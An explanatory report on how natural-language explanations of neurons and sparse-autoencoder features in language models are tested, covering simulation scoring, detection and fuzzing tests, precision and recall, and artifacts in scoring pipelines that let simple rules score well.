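# Testing natural-language explanations of neural network internals by trying to refute them

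## What an explanation of a neuron or feature claims, and what would refute it

A neural network computes its output through many layers of arithmetic, and the numbers it produces along the way are unlabeled. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent. Since 2023, researchers have used language models for much of this work. One model looks at evidence about a small piece of another and writes a short English phrase describing what that piece represents, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) began the practice at OpenAI, using GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model.

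Many of these phrases sound right but are wrong. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat such a phrase as a hypothesis whose predictions can be tested by looking for cases where they fail. What counts as a failure depends on what the phrase claims, and one phrase usually makes several claims.

### Activations, neurons and features

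A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An activation is a number or vector that the network computes internally while processing an input. A neuron is one of the network's own units, a single position in the middle of a feed-forward layer. It is active on an input when its value is positive, by the convention given in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025).

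Many neurons are hard to explain in a phrase because they are active on several unrelated kinds of input. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to approximate activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a much longer vector f = ReLU(W₁(x − b₁) + b₂), where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Its decoder then reconstructs x as x̂ = W₂f + b₃. Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second pushes most entries of f to zero, and λ sets the balance. Each entry of f is the activation of one feature, and each feature has its own direction in activation space. Dictionaries contain thousands to millions of features, too many to inspect by hand.

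A neuron is part of the model, but an SAE feature is part of an approximation fitted to the model afterwards, and that approximation has its own faults.

### Writing an explanation

In the standard method, researchers run a large body of text through the model, keep the passages on which the feature is most active (often about ten), and ask a second model, the explainer, what they have in common. Feldhus and Kopf illustrate this with three fragments, one about childhood memories, one about a deep appreciation for science and one about the rewards of a career. The explainer answers "Personal experiences or opinions". That description fits, but so would "expressions of fondness" or "sentences from application essays", and the three fragments give no basis for choosing among them. Feldhus and Kopf add that the answer changes with the prompt and the choice of explainer.

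*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the recipe produced a convincing but wrong explanation. The feature was number 24625 at layer 23 of Qwen3-4b, an open-weight language model. It comes from a transcoder, a close relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce what one component of the model does to its input. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, described it as English negative contractions using "n't", often with auxiliary or modal verbs. But when Han and colleagues had language-model agents write test sentences, the feature's activation was zero on "won't" and "don't". It responded to "can't", specifically to the final 't after "can". GPT-5 was the explainer on both sides of their comparison, but only one side tested its guesses, so a more capable explainer does not account for the difference.

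*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports two more such cases. One feature was labelled "web development instructions", but texts written to fit that label did not activate it at all, because it was specific to the programming language Dart. Another was labelled "third-person singular verbs" but turned out to be active on the word "Hates" in film titles. In all three cases, the label names a category that contains the true trigger but is far too broad. This problem has been known since the method began. Bills and colleagues credit one team member in their contribution notes as the person who "first noticed explanations were overly broad".

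### Four claims in one phrase

A reader may take the explanation "negative contractions using n't" to mean that the feature is active on *all* such contractions. Any such contraction that doesn't activate the feature counts against this reading, and neither "won't" nor "don't" activates it.

A reader may also take the explanation to mean that the feature is active *only* on such contractions. Activity elsewhere, say on "cannot" or on a possessive "'s", would be evidence against this reading. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, combine the two readings. They treat an explanation as picking out a set of strings, and interpret it as the claim that the neuron's activation on a string is above zero if and only if the string belongs to that set. One GPT-2 XL neuron they examined had the explanation "days of the week". It was active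 on "Wednesday", inactive on "Thursday", and active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, so the claim failed in both directions.

An explanation may also cover what the feature does to the model's output. Someone who plans to edit a model by switching features off needs an explanation that is true of the output as well as the input. Huang and colleagues similarly distinguish information a model encodes from information it uses. The test is an intervention, which means changing an internal activation while the model runs and observing the effect on its output. If the explanation describes an effect that doesn't appear, that is evidence against it. The "n't" label doesn't describe an effect on output, so a reader who assumes that the feature helps the model *write* negative contractions has added an untested claim.

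The last claim, that this feature and not a similar one has the role described, is the easiest to miss. The evidence against it is a second feature that the same words describe just as well, even if the description is true of both. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that human experts had labelled in two small models and found only 235 different labels. 82.1% of the features shared their label with at least one other, and "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features across 18 layers. Picking one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits of information. The labels supplied 6.65 bits on average, which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven features.

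McCann expects machine-written labels to overlap even more, but did not measure them. The most common labels in this collection are nearly all about grammatical number, so the rate may well be lower for other kinds of features, but the logical point does not depend on the rate.

Different claims need different evidence. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a description as weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples, and as moderately supported if it also correctly predicts which unseen texts activate the feature and which don't. For stronger support, they want tests with hard negatives, which are texts that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature, and a demonstration that the description distinguishes the feature from its neighbours. Even this evidence would not establish a claim about the feature's role in the model's computation, which needs interventions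 with controls.

### Too broad, too narrow, precision and recall

An explanation is too broad if it covers inputs that don't activate the feature, and too narrow if it leaves out inputs that do. Being too broad lowers precision, which is the fraction of covered test inputs that activate the feature. Being too narrow lowers recall, which is the fraction of activating test inputs that the explanation covers.

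Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) give an example from vision in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a "pets" neuron is active on the first three. The explanation "animal" fits all six pictures, so its recall is 1, but its precision is 0.5 because the neuron is active on only three of them. The explanation "dog" has a precision of 1, but its recall is 2/3 because it leaves out the cat. Of the three explanations, only "pet" has a precision and recall of 1.

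The example also shows the weakness of a common check, in which people see the most activating inputs and judge whether the explanation fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues prove that this check measures only recall. "Animal" gets a perfect score, and so would "picture". The explainer wrote the phrase from the same evidence, so if the phrase is too broad because that evidence included no non-activating inputs, the check will miss the error for the same reason.

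The literature uses other names for these errors, and they conflict. Huang and colleagues, and Oikarinen and colleagues in their formulas, treat the explanation as a prediction about the neuron. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, treat the feature as a detector of what the label names, here reasoning, so their false positives are the other two groups' false negatives, and vice versa.

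| What happens | Effect | Huang and colleagues | Oikarinen and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature silent on an input the explanation covers | Too broad, lower precision | Type I error | False positive | False negative |
| Feature active on an input the explanation leaves out | Too narrow, lower recall | Type II error | False negative | False positive |

The term "sensitivity" can also be confusing. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) uses it for the share of suitable new texts on which a feature is active. Statisticians use the word for recall, but this share corresponds to precision as defined above. From here on, this report uses "too broad" and "too narrow" in place of all these names, and precision and recall keep the meanings already given.

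### The demand for refutable hypotheses

Even before explainer models existed, researchers tended to accept explanations because the examples looked right. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied on intuition and had too few hypotheses that an observation could contradict. They thought researchers too often assumed, without checking, that a method reflects something real about the model and that a few chosen examples are typical.

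Their first case study is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that when they replaced all of a network's learned parameters with random ones, many of these methods still produced nearly the same map. The maps also often resembled the output of a simple edge detector. People find edges striking, so the maps looked sensible whether or not they reflected the model. The second case study is single neurons. Researchers would look at the images that most excited a neuron and infer what it did, and sometimes draw conclusions about the whole network. But when other researchers removed a well-known "sentiment neuron" from a language model, the network's ability to detect sentiment barely changed.

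Leavitt and Morcos illustrate the kind of hypothesis they want by improving one in steps. They rate the first version, "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (a DNN is a deep neural network), very weak because nobody can say what it would mean for the neurons *not* to be the foundation. The next version predicts that such neurons exist, which is testable, but confirming it would reveal little about whether they matter. A better one predicts that removing them lowers the network's accuracy. The strongest predicts how much accuracy will fall and on which inputs, and is set against a rival hypothesis that the network relies on directions spread across many neurons.

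The saliency evidence concerns a different method, so it proves nothing directly about written explanations. The complaint about unrepresentative examples applies to them almost word for word, since the standard recipe starts from the top ten texts. The "n't" label does better than "foundation", because two contractions were enough to contradict it. It would still be weak by Leavitt and Morcos's standard, because it predicts no effect on the network's behaviour. That standard seems too strict for someone who only wants to know what activates a feature, which Oikarinen and colleagues defend as a legitimate aim, but it is the right one for anyone who plans to act on the explanation.

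In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) later held that an explanation of a network's mechanisms is valid only if it makes testable predictions. They also ask that it be "hard to vary", an idea they take from David Deutsch. This means that small edits should not be able to make the explanation fit contrary data without making it more complicated or less successful on new cases. The revised label in *SAGE* precisely describes a detector for the ending of "can't", but then adds "moderate activations with occasional spillover". The addition may be accurate, but it also makes the label easier to reconcile with many stray activations that would otherwise count against it.

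### Why one counterexample rarely settles the matter

A single counterexample seldom refutes an explanation of a feature, often because the explanation's wording is ambiguous. Huang and colleagues quote the explanation "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If the neuron does not activate on a question mark, it is unclear whether the explanation is wrong, because the first half predicts activity and the second half may withdraw that prediction. More than 30% of the explanations in the GPT-2 XL collection contain the phrase "related to", and similar wording, such as "pizza and related food items", leaves it unclear whether mozzarella counts. Human experts hedge too. Of the 70 features in McCann's collection that came with a note from the annotator, 39 had notes with words like "mostly" or "sometimes", which an automated pipeline that keeps only the headline label would discard.

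Activation is a matter of degree, and papers differ on how much counts as active. Huang and colleagues count any value above zero. When Han and colleagues check whether an explanation can generate activating texts, they count only values above half the highest activation in the original ten. Ma and colleagues use two cut-offs. A text from outside the label is a counterexample if it brings the feature above half its maximum, and a paraphrase of an activating text is a counterexample if the activation falls below a twentieth of the maximum. A text that drives a feature to a fifth of its maximum is therefore active under the first rule, inactive under the second, and no evidence either way under the third.

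Precision and recall also depend on which inputs the tester picks. Adding six more wild animals to the pictures above lowers the precision of "animal" from 0.5 to 0.25, though neither the neuron nor the explanation has changed. Results from interventions are even less decisive. Huang and colleagues treat one task in which a neuron has the predicted effect as strong evidence for its explanation, while a failed task only lowers confidence, because some untried task might have succeeded. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that switching off a feature the model uses may have no visible effect if a redundant pathway performs the same function.

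When a feature clearly fails to activate on text that fits its explanation, the problem may lie in the feature rather than the explanation. Tian and colleagues gave a language model examples of texts that activate a feature, without an explanation, and asked it to write more like them. They tested features from a large SAE fitted to the model Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts. The new texts did not seem to be the problem, because human raters judged 79% of a sample that had failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% for texts that did activate it. The sample was small, and the researchers had already discarded most features for practical reasons, so it is uncertain what share of the whole dictionary's features often fail to activate on similar texts.

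One known cause of patchy activation is absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" fails to activate on some relevant inputs because a more specific feature, such as "algebra", activates instead. The label "mathematics" is then too broad, which testing it on an algebra problem would show. An accurate label would be something like "mathematics, except where a more specific feature activates instead", but an explainer is unlikely to infer that from ten examples.

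## Simulation scoring: predicting activations from the explanation

Anyone who knows what makes a neuron active should be able to predict its activations on new text. To test this, Bills and colleagues gave the explanation to a language model that had no access to the neuron, had it guess the neuron's activation on every token of some real text, and measured how well the guesses matched the true values. This method, simulation scoring, became the standard way to grade explanations, and several later scores are substitutes that need less compute.

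### Explain, simulate, compare

GPT-4 both explained and simulated the neurons of GPT-2 XL. It wrote each explanation from a few top-activating excerpts, with every token shown beside its activation on a scale from 0 to 10. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that these excerpts worked better than random ones for writing explanations.

The simulator then received the phrase and other excerpts without their activations. For each token, it assigned a probability to every value from 0 to 10 and predicted the probability-weighted average. For example, a simulator that puts 70% on 9 and 30% on 5 predicts 7.8.

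The score is the Pearson correlation between true and simulated activations, with the tokens of all the excerpts pooled:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

Here aᵢ is the true activation on token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their means. A score of 1 means the simulated values rise and fall exactly in proportion to the true ones, and 0 means no linear relationship. Doubling every simulated value would not change r, so the simulator has to get the pattern right but not the scale.

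Suppose a neuron activates only on the token "2000", and the explainer labels it "the years 2000 and 2001". The test uses two four-word texts.

| Token | In | 2000 | they | moved | The | soup | was | cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated activation | 2 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The means are 1 and 1.5. The numerator is 60 and the sums of squares are 56 and 68, so r = 60/√(56 × 68) ≈ 0.97. The label is wrong about "2001", but this doesn't affect the score because neither text contains that year. Adding a third text, "Prices fell in August", with zeros in both rows, leaves the score at 0.97. If the third text is "Prices fell in 2001" instead, and the simulator predicts 9 for the last token, the score drops to 0.66. The neuron and the label are the same in both cases, so the difference in score comes from the choice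 of text.

### The results of 2023

Most of the explanations scored poorly. Bills and colleagues reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had an explanation scoring at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues later put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the neurons. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply as the model under study got larger. GPT-4 was worse than people at both writing explanations and simulating activations from them.

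A low score can therefore mean a bad explanation, a weak simulator or a neuron that no short phrase describes. Bills and colleagues found some evidence for the third possibility by searching for directions in activation space that were easier to explain than single neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction so that its activations better fitted the simulated ones, and repeated. In layer 10, these directions scored 0.718 on average. Adjusting a direction to fit its explanation makes a high score easier to get, but the size of the gap between these directions and single neurons suggests that the neurons themselves were a large part of the reason for low scores.

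Bills and colleagues also checked whether correlation was a sensible thing to measure. One worry was that GPT-4 might write phrases that GPT-4 could decode but people could not, so they asked human raters to compare explanations, and the raters preferred the ones with higher scores. The more demanding check, ablation scoring, replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL was running and measured the change in its predictions:

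ablation score = 1 − E[JSD(m(x, n = s(x)) ‖ m(x))] / E[JSD(m(x, n = μ) ‖ m(x))]

In this formula, m(x) is the model's normal output on text x, n = s(x) means that the neuron's activations are replaced with the simulated ones, and n = μ means that they are replaced with the neuron's average activation. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is averaged here over the positions in the text. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged and 0 if they do no better than the average. Atkinson and Feucht describe this score as the gold standard of the two, but it took a lot of compute, and Bills and colleagues found correlation a reasonable proxy and mostly used that.

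The ablation check gives some assurance that higher correlation scores reflect matches that affect the model's output. It still depends on the choice of text, because substituting simulated activations on texts without "2001" cannot reveal a mistake about "2001". It also does not show what the neuron is for. Bills and colleagues give the example of a neuron active on full stops, which could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or counting sentences. They also warn that a high-scoring explanation might do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, since it only describes a correlation.

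EleutherAI's *generating text using nl to simulate activations* describes a much larger version of the same substitution. If every feature of an SAE had a good explanation, a language model given those explanations could replace the SAE's encoder, and the original model should behave almost as before. If the model's behavior did get worse, it would be hard to attribute this to the explanations alone, because an SAE does not reproduce the model's activations perfectly even with its own encoder.

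In one part of the 2023 work, Bills and colleagues did try to refute explanations. GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to an explanation, the researchers recorded the neuron's activations on them, and GPT-4 revised the explanation based on the results. Scores went up, but the gain may understate the improvement, since narrowing an explanation raises its score only if the scoring texts include something the old version wrongly covered.

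### Why the usual sample misses explanations that are too broad

Most neurons and features are rarely active, so a random sample of text might contain no activity at all, which would leave the correlation undefined. The usual remedy is to mix random texts with ones that activate the neuron strongly. The version that Huang and colleagues analyse uses five of each.

Their example is the neuron from the table above, which is active only on "2000" although its label is "2000 and 2001". The label's precision is 0.5 if the test inputs contain the two years equally often. The five top texts all contain "2000", where the label is right, so the error can show up only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If a fraction p of all texts contains it, each random text misses it with probability 1 − p, and the chance that at least one exposes the error is

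1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p for small p.

Huang and colleagues do not give a value for p. If "2001" occurs once in every 32,000 tokens, which is probably the right order of magnitude for a recent year in web text, then about one 64-token excerpt in 500 contains it. That makes p = 0.002 and the chance of exposure 1 − 0.998⁵ ≈ 0.01, so a label that is wrong about half of what it names can get a perfect score in about 99 tests out of 100. It would take about 350 random texts to have an even chance of seeing "2001" at least once, and about 1,500 to have a 95% chance.

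Even when "2001" does appear, the penalty is small. Suppose each top text contains "2000" once, one random text contains "2001" once, and the simulator predicts full activation on both years and none elsewhere. Over 640 tokens, the correlation is about 0.91, well above the 0.8 that Bills and colleagues used to identify well-explained neurons. The score falls below 0.8 only when "2001" appears three times. The drop in the worked example was larger only because that example contained a single "2000".

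This weakness also appears outside contrived cases. Huang and colleagues audited 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8 and measured a mean precision of only 0.64.

The opposite mistake, a label that is too narrow, is much easier to detect. Suppose a neuron is active equally strongly and often on "2000" and "2001", but its label is "2000". Each top text now has an even chance of containing the omitted year, so the chance that at least one of five does is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 97%. The simulator predicts zero for that year, where the neuron is highly active, and the score falls. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, described this asymmetry in July 2024 as a bias toward recall. Its example is a feature active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A simulator given the explanation "the word stop" could mark every "stop" in the sample and still achieve a high correlation.

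Simulation scoring does detect explanations that are far too broad. If the label were "numbers" and one random text in five contained a number, the chance that five random texts would expose the error would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The method also detects explanations that are unrelated to the top texts, and ones that get the topic right but lead the simulator to mark the wrong words. It is weakest when an explanation is slightly too broad and the inputs it wrongly covers are rare. The "n't" label, which was right about "can't" and wrong about "won't", is a similar error, but random texts would expose it more often because contractions are much more common than any one year.

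Scoring on the five top-activating texts can also miss that an explanation is too narrow. Those texts show only what activates the neuron most strongly, so they may not include a secondary trigger that activates it half as strongly.

### Cheaper tests: detection, fuzzing, surprisal and embedding

Simulation needs a prediction for every token, which is expensive for dictionaries with millions of features. EleutherAI estimated that scoring a million features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at July 2024 prices would cost $96,000 by simulation and $2,540 by either of its two cheaper tests. Those prices are out of date, but the ratio of nearly 40 to 1 comes from token counts. On five examples, simulation used about 24,000 prompt tokens and the cheaper tests about 700.

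Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, develop these tests and add two more. They treat an explanation as a classifier that should separate texts where the feature is active from texts where it is inactive. They argue that SAE features are so rarely active that knowing *whether* one is active accounts for most of the variation in its activations. The last column of the table gives each test's rank correlation with simulation over 600 features.

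| Test | What the scorer receives | What it returns | Correlation with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Explanation and a text | A value for every token | – |
| Detection | Explanation and five texts | Yes or no for each text | 0.44 |
| Fuzzing | Explanation and five texts with marked tokens | Yes or no for each text | 0.70 |
| Surprisal | Explanation followed by a text | The probability of the text | 0.20 |
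| Embedding | Explanation and text, separately | A vector for each | 0.33 |

In detection, the scorer decides whether each whole text activates the feature. Given the explanation "words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position", it should accept a sentence about the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. The scorer doesn't have to find the word that activates the feature, so an explanation that captures only the general subject of the activating texts can do well.

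Fuzzing again tests whether the explanation predicts where in a text the feature is active. The scorer sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The correct items mark the tokens on which the feature is active, and the incorrect ones mark other tokens, chosen at random, in texts that also activate the feature. Someone who knew only that the feature had to do with football would struggle to tell the two apart. In EleutherAI's earlier experiments, the scorer struggled too, doing reasonably well on the correct items but failing on the mismarked ones, even though their marks were random.

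Surprisal scoring uses a base language model, one trained only to continue text, to compute how probable a text is after the explanation and after a fixed filler description, "Various unrelated sentences". The difference, log p(text | explanation) − log p(text | filler), should be larger for activating texts than for silent ones. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen activating text has a larger difference than a randomly chosen silent one, so 0.5 is chance. Each text takes two passes through the model, which in this case had 70 billion parameters, without generating any output.

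Embedding scoring treats the explanation as a search query. A small encoder turns the explanation and each text into vectors, and texts that activate the feature should lie closer to the query than texts that don't. Paulo and colleagues used an encoder with 400 million parameters, which potentially makes this the fastest of the tests. A 7-billion-parameter encoder gave similar scores. Surprisal and embedding scores agree with each other much better (0.79) than either agrees with simulation. Both probably respond mostly to whether the explanation and text share a subject, which would explain why they are poor substitutes for a token-by-token test. Paulo and colleagues also propose an intervention score for features that are easier to describe by their effect on the output.

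Paulo and colleagues also improved the sample by drawing 100 texts that activated each feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that did not activate it. This helps to catch explanations that are too narrow. One feature in Gemma 2 9B was active on "buffer" but also on "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". Given only the top examples, an explainer described "the concept of a buffer", which scored 0.74 on detection. Given examples from the whole range, it mentioned the other words and scored 0.93. A wider range of examples can also make the explanation worse. For a feature about food and leftovers, the explanation written from the wider range was a vague remark about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54 on detection, close to chance, while the one written from top examples scored 0.89.

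Even 100 silent texts are unlikely to include "2001". Each text is 32 tokens long, so at the rate assumed earlier one in 1,000 contains that year, and the chance that any of the 100 does is just under 10%. If one does and the scorer wrongly accepts it, the scorer is still correct on the other 99. Fuzzing is even less likely to expose the error, because "2001" would have to appear in a text that also contains "2000" and then be among the randomly marked tokens. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of the data, so random silent texts seldom contain the relevant word and can't show whether a feature responds to it everywhere or only in a certain context.

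Typical scores are modest. With Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer, the median explanation scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, compared with 0.51 on both for a randomly chosen explanation. Keeping the same explainer but replacing the scorer with an 8-billion-parameter model lowered both medians to 0.69.

### Simulation in 2025 and 2026

Simulation is no longer the default for large dictionaries, but researchers still use it. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used correlation with true activations to judge a system that splits a neuron's activity into several distinct meanings and refines an explanation for each. They report significantly higher correlations than single-attempt explainers achieve. Correlation suits this purpose fairly well because it can detect explanations that are too narrow, such as those that miss some of a neuron's meanings. Neuronpedia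 still offers OpenAI's way of writing explanations as its *oai_token-act-pair* method, but newer models now write them. It also offers fuzzing as a scoring method. Its *eleuther_fuzz* score uses 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts and averages the share of each that the scorer gets right.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) raises doubts about whether simulation scores are repeatable. The researchers ran the same features through the pipeline several times with one element changed, such as the random draw of activating texts or the wording of the explanation. They calculated how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features, on a scale where 1 is perfect reliability and anything below 0.5 is poor. When they redrew the texts, the reliability of simulation was approximately zero in both models (−0.02 and −0.05),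 and the ten best-explained features in one draw had no dependable overlap with the ten best in another. When they only reworded the explanations, reliability was 0.86 and 0.93, so simulation does respond to an explanation's content as long as the texts stay the same.

Detection was the most stable test overall, but even it was unstable when the texts changed (0.18 and 0.07). Fuzzing, the closest substitute for simulation in the table above, was unreliable even when only the wording changed (0.24 and 0.27). The study covers one layer in each of two models and a single scorer, so the exact figures may not carry over. But it suggests that an average over hundreds of features can look steady while the score of any particular explanation depends heavily on which texts are in the test.

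Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, criticise the scales on which the scorer predicts activations. On a scale from 0 to 10 set by the feature's maximum, one extreme activation pushes most of the others into the lowest few values, which hides the differences among them. A yes-or-no answer ignores strength. They instead have the scorer rank three texts, with low, medium and high activation, using only the explanation. They tested this on 80 synthetic features, each with a correct explanation and a false one that swapped the high and medium triggers. Ranking favoured the correct explanation for all 80 features, the 0-to-10 scale for 67, and yes-or-no scoring for at most 22, which is unsurprising because both explanations predict activity on the same texts. Ranking would do little to test the "2000 and 2001" label, however, because the low-activation texts still come from an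 ordinary sample, in which "2001" is rare.

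## How a high score can arise without a correct explanation

An explanation can get a high score even if the scorer did not use it to work out where the feature is active. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) applied rules to existing test items that ignore both the explanation and the words of the text. The rules depend only on how the software constructs an item, such as a token's position in its window or the number of marked tokens. On several public sets of test items, they beat language models that had read the explanation.

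### Cues in the marks

Neuronpedia had stored fuzzing runs for 500 randomly chosen SAE features of GPT-2 small. In fuzzing, a language model judges whether the marked tokens in a text fit an explanation. A typical run had 20 texts that activated the feature and 5 that did not, with arbitrary tokens marked in those 5.

The activating texts are 17-token windows around the feature's strongest activation, which falls on the centre (ninth) token in 91.3% of them. The software marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the window's maximum, and this almost always includes the centre token. Silent windows have no activations, so the software uses a random-number generator to choose which positions to mark. It resets the generator to the same seed each time, so the marks fall in the same places in every silent window, and almost never on the centre token.

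Chen's centre rule answers "yes" if the ninth token has a mark and "no" otherwise. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating texts that a scorer accepts and the share of silent texts that it rejects, so guessing gets 0.5. Silent windows carry 3.6 marks on average and activating windows carry 1.9, so another rule that uses only the number of marks reached 0.969.

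The result for the centre rule is less certain than the result for the count rule. Neuronpedia did not store which tokens it had marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the scoring code and had to infer which version of the code produced the runs. A wrong guess would change where the marks fall in silent windows but not how many there are. If the marks in silent windows actually fell at random, the centre rule would score 0.880 and would beat the language models in only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is no clear advantage.

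Other pipelines have different cues. In 27 newer Neuronpedia runs on Gemma 2 2B, the windows are longer and the peak can be anywhere, so the centre rule scores close to chance (0.552), but the count rule scores 0.981 against 0.794 for the language models. The current version of delphi, EleutherAI's scoring software, always marks position 24 in a silent window. Only 4.3% of activating windows have a mark there, so a rule that rejects any window marked at position 24 rejects all the silent windows and accepts 95.7% of the activating ones. Delphi also reuses a random seed, so the explainer has already seen 10 of the 50 test examples for each feature.

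It is possible to work out how well any rule based only on the marks could do. Let P₊ be the share of activating texts to which the rule answers "yes", and P₋ the share of silent texts. Then

balanced accuracy = ½(P₊ + 1 − P₋) = ½(1 + P₊ − P₋).

Such a rule assigns "yes" to some patterns of marks and "no" to the rest. The difference P₊ − P₋ is largest when the rule assigns "yes" to exactly the patterns that are more common in activating texts. This maximum is the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions of patterns, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no pattern in common. So no such rule can score above ½(1 + TV). If the two distributions are identical, every such rule scores 0.5, and a scorer has to use something other than the marks to do better.

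### Finding the right text without finding the right token

Simulation has no marks, but its usual mix of top-activating and random texts provides another cue. OpenAI's published data for GPT-2 XL lists each neuron's five top-activating texts first. For 400 of these neurons, Chen predicted an activation of 1 on every token of the first five texts and 0 on every other token. This rule had an average correlation score of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations based on the explanations. The result shows how high a simulator can score by identifying which texts contain activity, without identifying which tokens do. It doesn't show that GPT-4 used this shortcut, since Chen thought of the rule after looking at the data and GPT-4 never saw the order of the texts.

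The correlation can be split into two parts to make this exact. Write a for the true activation on a token, A for the average of a over that token's text, and ā for the average over all the texts. Then

a − ā = (a − A) + (A − ā).

The first part is the token's difference from its own text, and the second is the text's difference from the other texts. The simulated activation s splits in the same way, with S as its text average. Multiplying the two expressions and adding up over all tokens gives four sums. Two of them multiply a token-level difference by a text-level difference. Those two are zero, because the text-level difference is constant within a text and the token-level differences in a text add up to zero. This leaves

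Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) = Σ(a − A)(s − S) + Σ(A − ā)(S − s̄).

The squared differences in the denominator of the correlation split in the same way. Let η² = Σ(A − ā)² / Σ(a − ā)² be the share of the variation in true activations that lies between texts, and θ² the same share for the simulated ones. Dividing through gives

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − θ²) + r_b ηθ,

where r_w is the correlation within texts and r_b is the correlation between text averages. If a rule predicts the same value for every token in a text, all of its variation is between texts. Then θ = 1, the first term disappears, and the score is r_b η, which can't exceed η.

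In the earlier example with "In 2000 they moved" and "The soup was cold", 48 of the 60 in the numerator comes from within the texts and 12 from between them. Since η² = 8/56, a rule that predicted 1 throughout the first text and 0 throughout the second would score √(8/56), or about 0.38, without singling out "2000".

Across the 400 neurons, η averaged 0.288, well above GPT-4's score. Chen also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Using GPT-4's explanations, Jev scored 0.197, a lead of 0.037 over GPT-4. Of that lead, 0.027 came from the between-text part and 0.010 from the within-text part, so Jev was mainly better at telling which texts activated a neuron. An explanation that gives only the general subject of those texts could be enough for that.

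### Do scorers use the cues?

The centre rule's success doesn't show that language models follow it, so Chen looked at items where the cue points to the wrong answer. For the first 50 features in the SAE, each of three language models had judged 11 activating windows without a centre mark and 5 silent windows with one. A scorer that followed the cue would have got all 16 wrong, but the three models got 14, 14 and 15 right. Sixteen items is a very small sample, and these marks are also reconstructions.

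The evidence on the count cue is less clear. The language models did somewhat better on features where the count rule also did well, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. The models may have responded to the number of marks, or the models and the rule may both do well on features with a sharply defined trigger.

A cue that raises scores might raise them about equally for every feature and leave the ranking intact. To test this, Chen had Jev simulate 49 features twice, once on Neuronpedia's centred windows and once on windows cut at random from ordinary text. Under a criterion fixed in advance, the cue did harm if Jev's scores on the centred windows correlated more strongly with the centre rule's scores than with Jev's own scores on the random windows. The rank correlations were 0.51 with the centre rule's scores and 0.73 with Jev's scores on the random windows, so the criterion for harm was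 not met.

That test could miss a moderate effect. When Chen tried it on artificial rankings that mixed the two influences, it detected harm only when the cue made up at least 60% of the mix. Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on the centred windows to 0.331 on the random ones, but the random windows are also longer and include a larger share of random text, so the cue may not account for the whole drop.

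The cue is a bigger problem for scorers trained on such data. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's windows to predict which tokens activate a feature, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as high. On randomly cut windows, the model trained with explanations scored only 0.193.

### Removing the cues and reporting a baseline

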